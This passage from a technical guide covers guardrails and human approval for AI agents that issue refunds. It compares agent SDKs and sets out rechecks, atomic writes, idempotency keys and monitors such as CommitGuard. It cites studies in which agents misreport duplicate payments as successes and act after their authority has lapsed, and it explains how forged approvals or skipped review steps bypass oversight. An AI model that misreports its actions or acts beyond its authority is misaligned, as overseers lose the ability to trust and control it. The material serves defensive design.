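OpenAI's tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which run the developer's own code, and only where the developer attaches them. In the JavaScript SDK, they don't apply to hosted tools or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Agent-level guardrails can't replace them, because input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer.

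Some of these uncovered tools can still require approval. A reviewer might approve a shell command that sends money through the payment service, and the guardrail on the refund function wouldn't check it. The shop should therefore let only the refund function reach the payment service. For shell commands and file edits, developers can also supply a callback that approves or rejects the call in code. If the callback returns a decision, the run doesn't pause for a person.

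Other kits have similar gaps. Pydantic's tool guard doesn't cover tools that run on the model provider's servers, or calls that the kit hands back for the application to execute. If a developer mistypes a tool's name when listing it for the guard, such as `send_monye` instead of `send_money`, the real tool runs unguarded, although the kit warns about the unknown name at the end of a successful run.

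Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, fails closed in such cases. It rejects any call that no approval policy matches, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*. If an approval policy is active and a tool would run on a remote server where Inspect cannot intercept the call, Inspect raises an error before the model can use the tool.

### What other kits rerun

According to Pydantic's documentation, a tool guard can allow a call, block it, change its arguments, ask the model to try again or request approval. If it requests approval, the run ends. The application later starts a new run with the message history and the reviewer's answer, and the guard runs again. A second request for approval has no effect, but the guard's other decisions still apply, so it can block a call that the reviewer approved if it has begun to refuse such calls. The application can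 also supply newly read data to the new run.

That sequence applies when the guard triggers the approval request. If a developer instead marks a tool as always needing approval, they should test whether the guard runs before the pause.

Vercel's AI SDK, a JavaScript and TypeScript toolkit, reruns its approval policy after a person approves a tool call. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes the usual chat setup, in which the server doesn't store the conversation between requests but rebuilds it from messages sent by the user's browser. Before running an approved tool in this setup, the SDK checks the arguments against the tool's schema and evaluates the policy again. In the sample policy for payments, only administrators may pay, and amounts over 1,000 need approval. If a user loses the administrator role while the payment awaits approval and the server supplies the current role, the policy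 denies the payment despite the approval.

But the message history in this setup comes from the browser, so a user can alter it. If the shop used the default settings for its customer chat, a customer could forge an approval for a refund that otherwise met the policy. To prevent this, the shop can set an optional secret, which the server uses to sign each approval request. The server then refuses any approval whose tool name, call identifier or arguments don't match the signature. The signature doesn't cover the order record, so the policy check still has to read the current version.

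In Inspect, automatic approvers can review tool calls first and pass doubtful ones to a person. Inspect converts the arguments to the tool's data types before any approver sees them, then runs the tool with arguments rebuilt from the approved version. This protects the arguments, but it doesn't include rereading outside records.

| Kit | What happens again after approval | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
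| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Guides do not state whether tool guardrails rerun | Context saved with the run, unless the application replaces it |
| Pydantic's kit | The tool guard runs again | Message history and whatever the application gives the new run |
| AI SDK | The schema check and the approval policy run again | Messages from the browser, current tool definitions and settings from the server |
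| Inspect | The software rebuilds the arguments | The approved arguments |

### Side effects that happen twice

A guardrail that takes a slot from a rate limiter should do so only after approval. Otherwise, one refund will use two slots, the first three hours before the shop pays. The software should record the slot under the call's identifier so that a retry reuses it.

Running a guardrail twice can also duplicate alerts and log entries. If a guardrail notifies the fraud team about every refund over 150 euros, the team will receive two messages about the 180-euro refund and may think there are two refunds. Each log entry should include the call's identifier and whether the check ran before or after approval.

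Guards can run more often than a developer expects. In Pydantic's kit, the guard on the user's prompt also runs again when a run resumes, although the user has written nothing new. Even without an approval, if another component sends the model an altered copy of the prompt, the guard can run on both the copy and the original during one request.

### Guardrails that change the arguments

OpenAI's tool input guardrails can allow or refuse a call but not edit it. In Pydantic's kit, a guard can replace the arguments, but the message history keeps the model's original ones. If the shop built its approval screen from the history, the tool could send different text from what the reviewer approved.

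The kit's ready-made filter for card numbers shows how this can happen. It looks for 13 to 19 digits that start with 2 to 6 and pass the Luhn test, a simple sum that card numbers must satisfy. About one random number in ten passes that test. Suppose the refund call includes a 16-digit number identifying the returned parcel. If the filter mistook it for a card number and replaced it after approval, the refund would go out with an unusable reference. A recheck that compared fingerprints would instead stop the refund each time the reviewer approved the same call.

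Some edits give a wrong result when software applies them twice. A guardrail that converts euros to cents turns 180 into 18,000, and a second run turns that into 1,800,000. Removing spaces from an order number is safe to repeat, because the second run has nothing left to remove. Programmers call such an operation *idempotent*. For an edit *f* and any input *x*, this means

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

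The AI SDK avoids the double conversion by keeping both the model's original input and the converted one. When the run continues, the SDK converts the original 180 again and compares the result with the approved 18,000. If they differ, the call doesn't run. Inspect blocks hidden edits differently, by requiring an approver to return a new version of any call it changes. If the approver instead alters the existing call and approves that, the call doesn't run.

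Edits therefore belong before the approval request. After approval, the guardrail should refuse any call that it would have to change.

### Reused verdicts

A guardrail may cache its result to save time. If it caches the result for a refund call under the call's arguments, the run after approval returns the earlier result without checking the order again. The log will show two passes, although the guardrail checked the refund only once.

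Pydantic's kit also reuses verdicts when it runs inside a workflow that stores the result of each step, as Temporal workflows do. After a crash, the shop therefore doesn't pay again for a guard that uses a model, and the verdict can't change during recovery.

But recovery can take a long time. Suppose the recheck passes at 13:00 and the server fails before the refund runs. If the workflow resumes at 13:40, it will use the verdict from 13:00 and miss any change in those 40 minutes. The recorded verdict should include the time of the check, and the refund function should reject any verdict more than a few seconds old.

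### Old data in the saved context

The state that the Agents SDK saves includes the application's *context*, the data the developer gave the run. If the application put the order record into the context at 10:00, a guardrail that runs again at 13:00 will read that old record and still find 240 euros refundable, despite the colleague's refund (change A).

Both versions of the kit let the application supply a new context when it loads the state. In Python, the `context_override` option replaces the saved context but doesn't delete it from the stored file, so any private data in that file remains there. In JavaScript, the application can choose between two strategies. *Merge*, the default, adds the saved approval decisions to the new context. *Replace* uses the new context as it is, which suggests that the saved decisions don't carry over, so a developer who chooses it should test what happens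 to the approval.

A simpler solution is to put only identifiers in the context, such as the order and customer numbers, and have the guardrail look up the rest each time. This also keeps personal details out of the saved file. OpenAI warns developers to treat the context as stored data and not to put secrets in it unless they want those secrets included in the saved state.

### Resuming a run after an update

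OpenAI recommends that JavaScript developers install two versions of the SDK side by side under different names. The shop's code can then read the version marker saved with a waiting run and send the run to the matching version.

The SDK also finds each agent by name when it loads a JavaScript run, and it raises an error if two agents in the same run share a name. Renaming the support agent while refunds are waiting could also cause trouble, because the saved runs still contain the old name.

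Following this advice can bring back outdated guardrail rules. Suppose developers find at noon that the guardrail doesn't subtract earlier refunds, and they install a corrected version. At 13:00 the waiting refund resumes on the old code, and if that code includes the guardrail, the check again ignores earlier refunds. The shop can use the old code to load the run and interpret its arguments, but it should run the guardrail in a separate service that always uses the current rules.

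Inspect has a related problem when someone retries an evaluation. It restores the approval policies saved in the log, even if the task's policies have changed since. To apply a tightened policy, a team has to edit the saved settings in a copy of the log or start a new evaluation.

The shop can remove an old version only when no saved runs still need it. Otherwise it has to cancel those runs and ask the agent to propose the refunds again.

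### Standing approvals

In the Agents SDK, the application can store an approval for one call or a standing approval for all calls to the same tool during the rest of the run. The SDK saves a standing approval with the run, so it survives a restart. A reviewer who gives one for the 180-euro refund also approves any later refund in that run, whatever its amount or order.

For later refunds, the SDK finds the stored decision and doesn't create an interruption, so the application's first check, which an interruption triggers, never runs. A guardrail that runs only before the pause might not run either. The check inside the refund function still runs, which is a strong reason to have one.

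A run that pauses several times can last for days. If a reviewer gives a standing approval on Monday and the fraud team blocks prepaid cards on Tuesday, the same run can still propose a refund to a prepaid card on Wednesday without pausing for review. Standing rejections last just as long, so a reviewer who uses one to reject a refund for the wrong amount also blocks the corrected refund.

The shop can leave this option off the approval screen for refunds. If it wants to pay small refunds without review, it can exempt them in the approval rule, for example up to 50 euros. The recheck can then confirm that each unreviewed refund is within that amount and the week's total.

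### Guardrails that are models

A guardrail that uses a language model to judge whether a refund looks fraudulent can give different answers for the same refund. Suppose it refuses 2% of good calls and 90% of bad ones each time it runs. If a call must pass twice, the guardrail refuses more good calls as well as more bad ones.

How many more depends on how strongly the two answers are related. Let *p* be the chance that one run refuses a call, and let ρ be the correlation between the runs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The second run matters only when the first one allowed the call. The chance that at least one of them refuses it is

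*P* = *p* + (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Good calls refused | Bad calls caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.98% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 90% |

When the same model checks the same text before and after approval, its errors are probably highly correlated, because a confusing message is likely to cause a mistake both times. The second run then adds delay and expense but little protection.

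Independent runs are not clearly better. In a batch of 1,000 refund requests, 10 of them bad, a second independent run would catch 0.9 more bad refunds on average but refuse about 19 more good ones. If the reviewer has already rejected half of the bad refunds that got past the first run, the second run catches only 0.45 more and still refuses about 19 good ones. A reviewer has also already spent time on each of those good refunds.

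Retries weaken this kind of guardrail because repeating a refused recheck gives a bad refund another chance to pass. If each check has a 90% chance of refusing the refund and the answers are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The software should therefore keep a refusal until the model's input changes.

In most cases the shop should run the model once, before approval, and save the verdict with a fingerprint of everything the model read. As with reused approvals, the software must read all of that material again after approval to calculate a new fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the shop can keep the verdict, because the model would be judging the same material. If they differ, for example because the customer has sent another message, the shop should run the model again.

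### Where each check belongs

| Check | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the arguments | Yes | Yes, since the tool may have changed |
| Edits, such as removing private data | Yes | No, only compare |
| Permissions, limit and refundable amount | Yes | Yes, with current data |
| Card that would receive the money | Find and record it | Find it again and compare |
| Fraud model | Yes | Only if what it read has changed |
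| Rate limit | See whether a slot is free | Take the slot |
| Approval genuine, unexpired and unused | No | Yes |
| Call identical to the approved one | No | Yes |

The shop can put these checks in one function if the function knows which phase it is in. The phase should come from the code that calls it, never from the model's arguments, because an agent that could choose "before" would avoid the tests of the approval. This pseudocode leaves out the exceptions that a reviewer may grant:

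```
check_refund(call, phase, approval):
    order = read_order(call.order)       # current record
    limit = read_refund_limit()          # current rule
    card  = find_card(order)

    if the agent may not refund this order:   refuse
    if call.amount > limit:                   refuse
    if call.amount > order.refundable:        refuse

    if phase is BEFORE:
        if no rate-limit slot is free:        refuse
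        if fraud_model flags the call:        refuse
        return pass, with a snapshot

    if phase is AFTER:
        if approval is missing, expired,
           withdrawn or used:                 refuse
        if hash(call) != approval.call_hash:  refuse
        if card != approval.card:             refuse
        if the fraud model's input changed
           and fraud_model flags the call:    refuse
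        if take_slot(call.id) fails:          refuse
        return pass

    refuse                                    # unknown phase
```

The application calls the function with `BEFORE` when it receives the interruption, and the refund function calls it with `AFTER` before paying. Any error, such as a failed lookup, also counts as a refusal. The second phase requires the shop's own approval record for the call, so a standing approval in the kit isn't enough to pass it. To pay small refunds without review, the shop has to create such a record under its own rule.

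## Joining the last check to the action

The recheck at 13:00 also leaves a gap. If the software reads the order, finds nothing wrong and makes the refund 0.2 seconds later, a colleague can still refund 100 euros in between (change A). At the earlier rate of one relevant change per eight hours, the chance of a relevant change in that gap is about 7 in a million per refund. A shop that pays 100 refunds a day would see one about once in four years and could reasonably ignore it.

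A change is much more likely when many programs update the same total. Suppose a large marketplace has one refund budget for the day and its agents pay ten refunds a second. The chance that the total changes at least once within 0.2 seconds is then 86%. Most of these changes are harmless while plenty of money is left. But near the limit, several refunds can pass the recheck on the same total and together overspend the budget.

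An attacker can also aim for the gap between the check and the write, or keep trying until a change lands in it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of operation on PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. When they placed each change in that gap, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2% did.

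### Checks that are separate tool calls

The gap grows if the agent calls one tool for the recheck and another for the refund. Lilienthal and Hong study this kind of gap with TOCTOU-Bench, their set of 66 AgentDojo tasks. They tested three measures against it:

- *Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and rely on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
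- *State monitoring* halts the agent before a risky pair of calls. A language model decides from the tools' descriptions which pairs are risky. The monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- *Tool fusing* combines a risky pair into one tool, which removes the wait for the model between the two steps.

With all three, the share of executed task runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from roughly eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that finds 14% of those 55 would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66, so both percentages may count only the cases the monitor detected.

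These tests involve no human approval, so fusing the check and the action helps with the refund only after approval, when one function should do both the recheck and the payment. That function still runs the two steps in sequence, so another program can change the customer's order between them.

### Checking and writing in one step

An operation is *atomic* if nothing else can happen in the middle of it. A database can do this with a *conditional write*, which carries its own condition and changes nothing if the condition is false. The refund needs only one:

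```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded_cents = refunded_cents + 18000
WHERE  id = 5512
  AND  paid_cents - refunded_cents >= 18000
  AND  card_id = 81;
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. If it changed one, the shop can pay the refund, and if it changed none, the shop refuses it. No row matches after change A, because only 14,000 cents are left, or after change C, because the order has a different card. After change B, the update succeeds because it doesn't test the phone number or the order's version.

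If two refunds on the order arrive together, the second waits until the first has finished. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the database then rechecks the condition on the updated row. So only one of two 180-euro refunds can succeed.

The update records the refund but doesn't move any money. The payment request that follows should name card record 81 and not "the card on file". Otherwise, a card change just after the update could still redirect the money.

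Many services offer a conditional write that tests only a version. In HTTP, a program can send the version it last read in an `If-Match` header, and the server makes the change only if that version is still current. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure without such a test. One agent session queued a change to a file for approval, and a second session then changed the file. When the first change ran, the software checked the user, the path and the permission but not the file's version, and it overwrote the newer content. In 300 controlled cases, a version test blocked all 160 outdated writes and allowed all 140 valid ones. The test has to be part of the write, because another change can arrive between a separate check and the write.

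A version test also stops harmless changes, as it would after change B. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happened when they forced a change into the gap:

| Method | Attempts ending in an unsafe write | Harmless changes that stopped the write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
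| Write if the stated conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Transaction that locks the row | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

Stated conditions protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of, even though they look best here. In five further cases, the researchers introduced a danger that the conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that had expired. The conditional write went ahead in all five. The version test stopped three, and it missed the other two because the change was in a different table.

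The version number must come from the software's own log of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If a harmful change happened to bring the record's version to that number, the test passed.

### Conditions that depend on other records

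The agent's limit and the day's refund total are probably not in the order's row. The shop can keep the day's total in its own row and update that row and the order's row conditionally in one *transaction*, which groups database steps so that they all take effect or none do. If either update finds no matching row, the software cancels both.

An update is riskier when it relies on a fact in a row that it does not change. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an update in Read Committed mode can see the newest version of the row it is changing but older versions of other rows. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a program that deletes a file only if a search within the deletion's condition finds no references to it. When another program was adding a reference at the same time, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. The fault disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's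 row first, which raised the median time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

A *serializable* transaction solves the problem without explicit locks. The database cancels a transaction if the result could not have come from running the transactions one after another, and the software then has to retry it. In the forced tests, the software had to retry every time the other program changed the row.

The order's balance and the day's total need an atomic check, but the limit can usually do without one. Peng and Wu, in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, require each outcome to match what the actions would produce if they ran one at a time in some sequence. If the shop lowers the limit 0.1 seconds after the recheck, the refund is as valid as one that finished just before the change. But if two refunds of 180 euros both pass on an order with 240 euros left, no sequence makes both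 valid.

It is less clear how to join a permission check to the action. Zheng and colleagues count a write as unsafe if somebody revokes the permission between the check and the write, however short the gap. When a separate service checks permissions, they suggest that the service issue a token for its decision and that the software validate the token as part of the write.

### Locks and reservations during the review

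A conditional write rejects the refund at 13:00 if a colleague has already used the money. The shop can instead protect the money starting at 10:00, so that it is still available if the refund is approved. It can lock the order, which makes others wait, or make a *reservation*, which sets aside only the 180 euros.

| Method | Colleague's refund of 100 euros at 11:00 | Approved refund of 180 euros at 13:00 |
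|---|---|---|
| Conditional write only | Goes through | Refused |
| Lock on the order | Waits until 13:00, then refused | Goes through |
| Reservation of 180 euros | Refused immediately, since only 60 euros are free | Goes through |

Peng and Wu compared these methods with an approval that took one second. Meanwhile, 16 transfers arrived that used different budgets, and one arrived that competed for the same budget. A single lock for the whole system delayed the unrelated transfers by about a second. A lock on the one budget delayed only the competing transfer. A reservation rejected the competing transfer immediately and didn't delay the others. With only a recheck, the competing transfer went first, and the approved transfer failed.

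A lock that lasts one second in a test would last three hours in the shop, and it would block harmless work on the order, such as changing a phone number. An ordinary database lock ends when the program holding it disconnects, so it can't last through a pause in which no process is running. The shop would have to store the lock as a separate record.

A reservation suits divisible amounts, such as money, stock or seats. The software must also create it atomically, or two requests could reserve the same euros. If the reviewer rejects the refund or the request expires, the software has to release the money. If she approves, the final update has to use the money reserved for that refund. If it checked only the unreserved amount, which is 60 euros, it would fail.

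But a reservation can block other people's work before anyone has approved the request. An agent that proposes many refunds could tie up the whole day's budget, so the shop should limit how much unapproved requests can reserve. A reservation also protects only the amount, so the refund still needs its recheck in case the card, the permissions or the rules have changed.

### Retries and idempotency keys

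Suppose the shop's software sends the payment request and gets no reply within ten seconds. The request may have been lost, or the payment service may have paid and only the reply was lost. If the software sends the request again, the customer may receive a second refund.

Checking whether the refund exists before trying again helps if the first request has already finished. But it may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services, including billing and email, with deliberate faults. The table shows how often the six strongest models repeated an action:

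| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the second problem unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. A lost request and a slow one look the same at first, because both time out and no refund appears on the list. Software that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a slow one if the delay is long enough, and the refund is then paid twice. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

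An *idempotency key* solves this if the service supports it. The caller sends the key with the request, and the service carries out at most one request per key. If the key arrives again, the service returns the first result. When Li let every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or created a new key for the retry.

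The software should therefore create the key, not the model. There are several ways to do it:

- *Agent-First Tool API* calculates the key from selected arguments and remembers it for 24 hours by default. If the key consisted of the order and the amount, two justified refunds of 30 euros for two broken cups would count as one.
- Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also include the agent and a time period. The software has to save this key, because recalculating it in the next period would give a different one.
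- The shop can use the identifier of the approval record. Each approval then has one key and can lead to only one refund.

Some software libraries resend requests automatically after a timeout. In Li's tests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% with such retries. The shop should turn off automatic retries for payments unless every attempt carries the same key. It also can't rely on the agent to report a double payment, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

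### What a crash leaves behind

The approval must also work only once. If the software marked it as used after paying, a crash between the two steps would leave it looking unused, and the restarted program could pay again. The software should therefore mark it first, as EffectMatch does. For the refund, this takes three steps:

1. In one transaction, the software changes the approval from "unused" to "sending", makes the conditional update and saves a payment instruction with the amount, the card and the key. If the approval is no longer valid or the order no longer matches, it cancels the whole transaction.
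2. It sends the instruction to the payment service.
3. When the service confirms the payment, it changes the approval to "paid".

A crash during step 1 changes nothing, because the database cancels an unfinished transaction. A crash between steps 1 and 3 leaves an approval marked "sending". The order's record shows 180 euros as refunded, but the shop's data doesn't show whether the customer has the money.

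If the payment service accepts keys, the restarted program can send the saved instruction again with the same key. It shouldn't run the whole refund function again, because only 60 euros are left and the conditional update would fail. The service may delete a key after a day or so, and would then treat a later attempt as a new payment.

Without keys, the shop needs a person to investigate. *effects* (2026), the documentation for part of mast, a kit that runs agents, describes this approach. mast saves each call before it runs and the result afterwards. A call without a result may or may not have taken effect, and *effects* says this gap "cannot be closed, only detected". After a restart, mast blocks further calls that could change anything, including all calls to unknown tools, until an operator has acknowledged the unfinished one.

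### Actions that cannot carry a condition

Many outside services can't take part in the shop's database transaction. *Beyond Approved Actions* groups services by how much control they offer. Some can hold a change for inspection before making it permanent. Others can't, but they accept idempotency keys and let the software look up the result. The rest offer neither. If it remains unclear what one of these services did, EffectMatch stops any work that depends on the action.

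An email usually belongs to the last group. The software can reduce the risk by checking just before sending and by giving the mail server the exact values it checked. If it passes the 12 approved addresses instead of the mailing list's name, someone who joins the list a moment later won't receive the message.

The shop can also hold the email in its own queue for ten minutes, during which anyone can cancel it. This *undo window* gives people time to notice a mistake, but if one relevant change happens every eight hours, it adds about a 2% chance of drift. The software must therefore repeat the recheck when the window ends, immediately before it sends the email.

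If the action turns out to be wrong, the shop may be able to compensate for it by sending a correction or asking the customer to return the money, but it can't take back an email the customer has read. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. A correction is also a new action with its own risks. Two employees who notice the same mistake might both correct it, so the correction needs a check and, in Zhang and colleagues' design, a new approval.

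When a task includes several actions, the one that is hardest to undo should usually come last. For example, an agent should email a customer about a refund only after the payment service has confirmed it. Otherwise, the agent may promise a refund that a failed check has blocked.

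## Handling a failed recheck and testing the whole sequence

After a colleague refunds 100 euros of the order (change A), the recheck at 13:00 stops the refund of 180 euros because only 140 are left. The customer is still waiting, so the shop needs a rule for what happens next. There are four options:

- *Refuse.* The request ends, and the agent or an employee tells the customer.
- *Refresh and ask again.* The software reads the current facts, and the reviewer decides on the same call again.
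- *Replan.* The agent reads the order again and works out what to propose now, if anything.
- *Narrow.* The software runs a smaller action that the approval already covers.

The choice depends mainly on whether the rules still allow the call. After change C, the new card, they do, so the software can show the reviewer the new card and ask again. If an administrator has withdrawn the agent's permission, the software should refuse. After change A, the call breaks a rule but the customer may still be owed money:

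| Response | Result after change A |
|---|---|
| Refuse | The customer gets no more than the colleague's 100 euros, which may be too little |
| Refresh and ask again | Useful only if the reviewer may pay more than the refundable amount |
| Replan | The agent finds the colleague's refund and can propose a suitable amount |
| Narrow | Not available, because the approval was for exactly 180 euros |

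Replanning is therefore usually the best response to change A.

### Why 140 euros is a new decision

If a developer let the software cut the refund to 140 euros, the customer would get back more in total than the reviewer approved, even though the payment itself would be smaller. She agreed to return 180 of the customer's 240 euros, and 140 euros plus the colleague's 100 would return the full price.

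The right amount depends on why the colleague paid. If the 100 euros settled the same complaint, the customer should get nothing more. If it was a first instalment of the 180, the customer should get 80. If it was for a separate problem, such as late delivery, 140 may be right. Code can't tell these cases apart, so a person has to approve the new amount.

The reviewer can avoid a second request by approving a limit in advance. If she had approved refunds up to a total of 180 euros on the order, the software could pay the remaining 80 without asking her. An approval of "up to 180 euros" would be ambiguous, because the colleague's refund might or might not count toward the limit.

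### Starting again from current facts

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes a rule called *reject-and-rerun*. A refusal returns the current state and a reason in a form that software can read. The agent's software then discards the stale attempt and any unfinished work that depends on it, such as a drafted email promising 180 euros. It loads the current facts and permissions and starts again from a reliable saved point. The new attempt gets its own identifier but can keep the same task identifier, so the shop can see that both attempts concern the same refund.

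Replanning without a new read is unlikely to help. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tested agents whose observations were two steps out of date. Querying the environment again raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, while replanning without a query raised it by only 1.5. When the observations were current, querying and replanning lowered success by 9.0 and 14.9 points respectively, so software should use them only when it has reason to think its observations are out of date. The study doesn't show that better information caused the gain, because a query whose result the agent never saw still raised success by 10.5 points.

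### CommitGuard

Santos-Grueiro matched responses to kinds of failure in the first version of the study on temporary authority, from July 2026. The tests used 54 simulated tasks, divided equally among browser work, work on records such as tickets, and work shared by several agents. Each task ran once normally and four times with a change that removed the agent's authority before it acted. These 270 runs included no recheck of the authority.

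The agent, based on the model Qwen2.5-7B, produced the result the user wanted in 262 runs. But in 207 of the 216 runs with a change, it made a lasting change after its authority had lapsed. A test that checked only whether the agent had finished its task would have missed nearly all of these failures.

*CommitGuard* is a monitor that checks four conditions immediately before a lasting action. Each has its own response:

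| What has failed | Example for the refund | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or approval is out of date | The refundable amount has fallen | Refresh or refuse |
| The action has a different target | The card has changed | Rebind or refuse |
| An earlier step is unfinished | The warehouse has not inspected the goods | Wait or replan |
| The action is no longer eligible | The reviewer has withdrawn her approval | Refuse |

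*Rebinding* means reconnecting the action to the right target. It is safe when a web page has redrawn the same button under a new identifier. It would be dangerous after change C, because the software would be approving the new card in the human's place.

When a check fails, CommitGuard can log the failure without blocking the action, block the action, or try to repair the failure first. One test ran 18 tasks, each with and without a harmful change. With logging only, the agent acted without authority in 17 of the 18 changed runs. With blocking, it did so in none of them, and all 18 unchanged runs still went ahead. In a smaller test of repair, CommitGuard obtained fresh authority in all six changed runs, and the agent finished the task.

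These tests paired each harmful change with an unchanged run, not with a harmless change, so they provide little evidence about overblocking. CommitGuard also did much worse in a small test with a proprietary model. It stopped all nine unauthorised actions but let through only one of 12 unchanged runs.

### What to tell the reviewer and the model

The reviewer needs to know that the refund did not run and what has changed since she was shown the figures. For change A, the message could be: "Not paid. A colleague refunded 100 euros of this order at 11:00, so 140 euros are left, not 240. Your approval is void." It should leave out the customer's new phone number, which doesn't affect her decision. The screen should show any new proposal separately, with nothing preselected.

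The message after a failed recheck must give the model enough information to correct its plan without suggesting that the approval still stands. For example, it could read, "The refund did not run. Only 140 euros are refundable because an employee refunded 100 euros at 11:00. The earlier approval has ended. Read the order and the customer's messages before proposing anything. Any new refund needs a new approval." If the shop suspects a thief changed the card, the message should give less detail, because the agent may pass the details on to the thief.

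Zheng and colleagues measured how the wording affects the model's next step. They blocked 1,839 proposals from four small models in situations where any retry would have been unsafe:

| What the notice contained | Models that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The same reason, with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
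| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from sending the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition added a small further gain, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. In every version, the software still had to block the retry.

Larger models also respond to clear notices. In Santos-Grueiro's test of five models, telling the agent about the change worked better than giving it a status tool. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of 36 runs without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished none, but Gemma 4 31B still finished 10 and Qwen2.5-7B finished 15.

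### When only part of a batch is stale

Suppose the reviewer approves ten refunds at once and two of them fail the recheck. If the refunds are independent, the software can pay the other eight and send back the two that failed. If actions belong together, such as cancelling an item and refunding it, the software should run both or neither.

The recheck has to run immediately before each action, because one refund can make the next one invalid. Two refunds of 120 euros on an order with 200 euros left would both pass if the software checked the whole batch first. If only one can go ahead, the shop should send both back to a person rather than let their position in the list decide which one.

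Approving actions in a batch can also hide individual decisions. OpenAI says that one approval in its Agents SDK can cover a sequence of actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking. If the screen changes after the first action, the second may act on the wrong target.

*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared reviewing calls in a batch with reviewing each call where it runs. The researchers tested LangChain, where added software can send calls directly to the tools and skip the step that holds back rejected ones. Batch review failed in four of the six workflows that did this. In three, a call ran before anyone could approve or reject it, and in the fourth, a call ran after being rejected. Reviewing each call where it runs worked in all nine workflows tested, including those six.

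### Limiting repeated requests

A refreshed request can go stale while it waits for approval. The earlier calculation gave a 31% chance of a relevant change during a three-hour wait. If that chance applies to each wait and every such change causes a failure, about 10% of requests would fail the recheck twice in a row, and about 3% would fail three times. Moving a repeated request to the front of the queue lowers the risk by shortening the wait. The shop can also reserve the money for a second request.

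After two failed rechecks on the same task, an employee should take over. *Right to History* uses a penalty as a limit. When a person rejects an action or nobody answers in time, the agent loses a fifth of the budget the system had reserved for it. This would discourage poor proposals, but it would be unfair after change A, when the agent made no mistake.

A new request also has to wait if the old action might still happen. This is possible after a timeout from the payment service, but not after a failed recheck. After a timeout, *AID-Guard* allows a replacement only once the service has confirmed that the first request had no effect and will reject that request if it arrives late. In 30 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment service, the researchers cancelled an existing payment and then made one replacement, with no duplicates.

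### When a check cannot finish

If a guardrail crashes or the order database doesn't respond, the software has to withhold the refund, even though neither failure is evidence of drift. It can leave the approval unused and repeat the recheck until the approval expires, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide again after a short outage. *Authority at Commit Time* similarly allows work to be queued while the authoritative service is down, but nothing takes effect until the service returns.

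Failing closed blocks valid work. When Santos-Grueiro removed any one of the signals it needs, CommitGuard blocked all 36 test actions, 18 unauthorised and 18 valid. The shop should therefore alert an operator when checks cannot finish, and count these cases separately from drift.

Developers also have to find out what their software does with an error. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a security company's guide, warns developers not to deny a call by raising an error from a guardrail, because the error either halts the whole run or disappears into the SDK's default error handler. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* adds that a direct call to its own checking function fails open. The action can continue if the check breaks, so the developer has to test for this and stop the action.

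### What strict enforcement costs

*AID-Guard* measures how much useful work a strict approval can block, using two models on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. The approval listed the exact calls and arguments in the benchmark's reference solution, and the agent could use each entry once.

| Model | Tasks completed without protection | With the strict approval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
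| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

Drift did not cause this loss. Of the 51 failures under protection, 13 were on tasks that also failed without it. In 33 of the other 38, the agent called a permitted function but with different arguments from those on the list. Some of these differences may have been harmless, such as a reworded email subject line.

A second experiment compared the strict approval with a *typed* one, which uses a template instead of one exact call:

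| Model | Exact call, one use | Template, one use | Template, three uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
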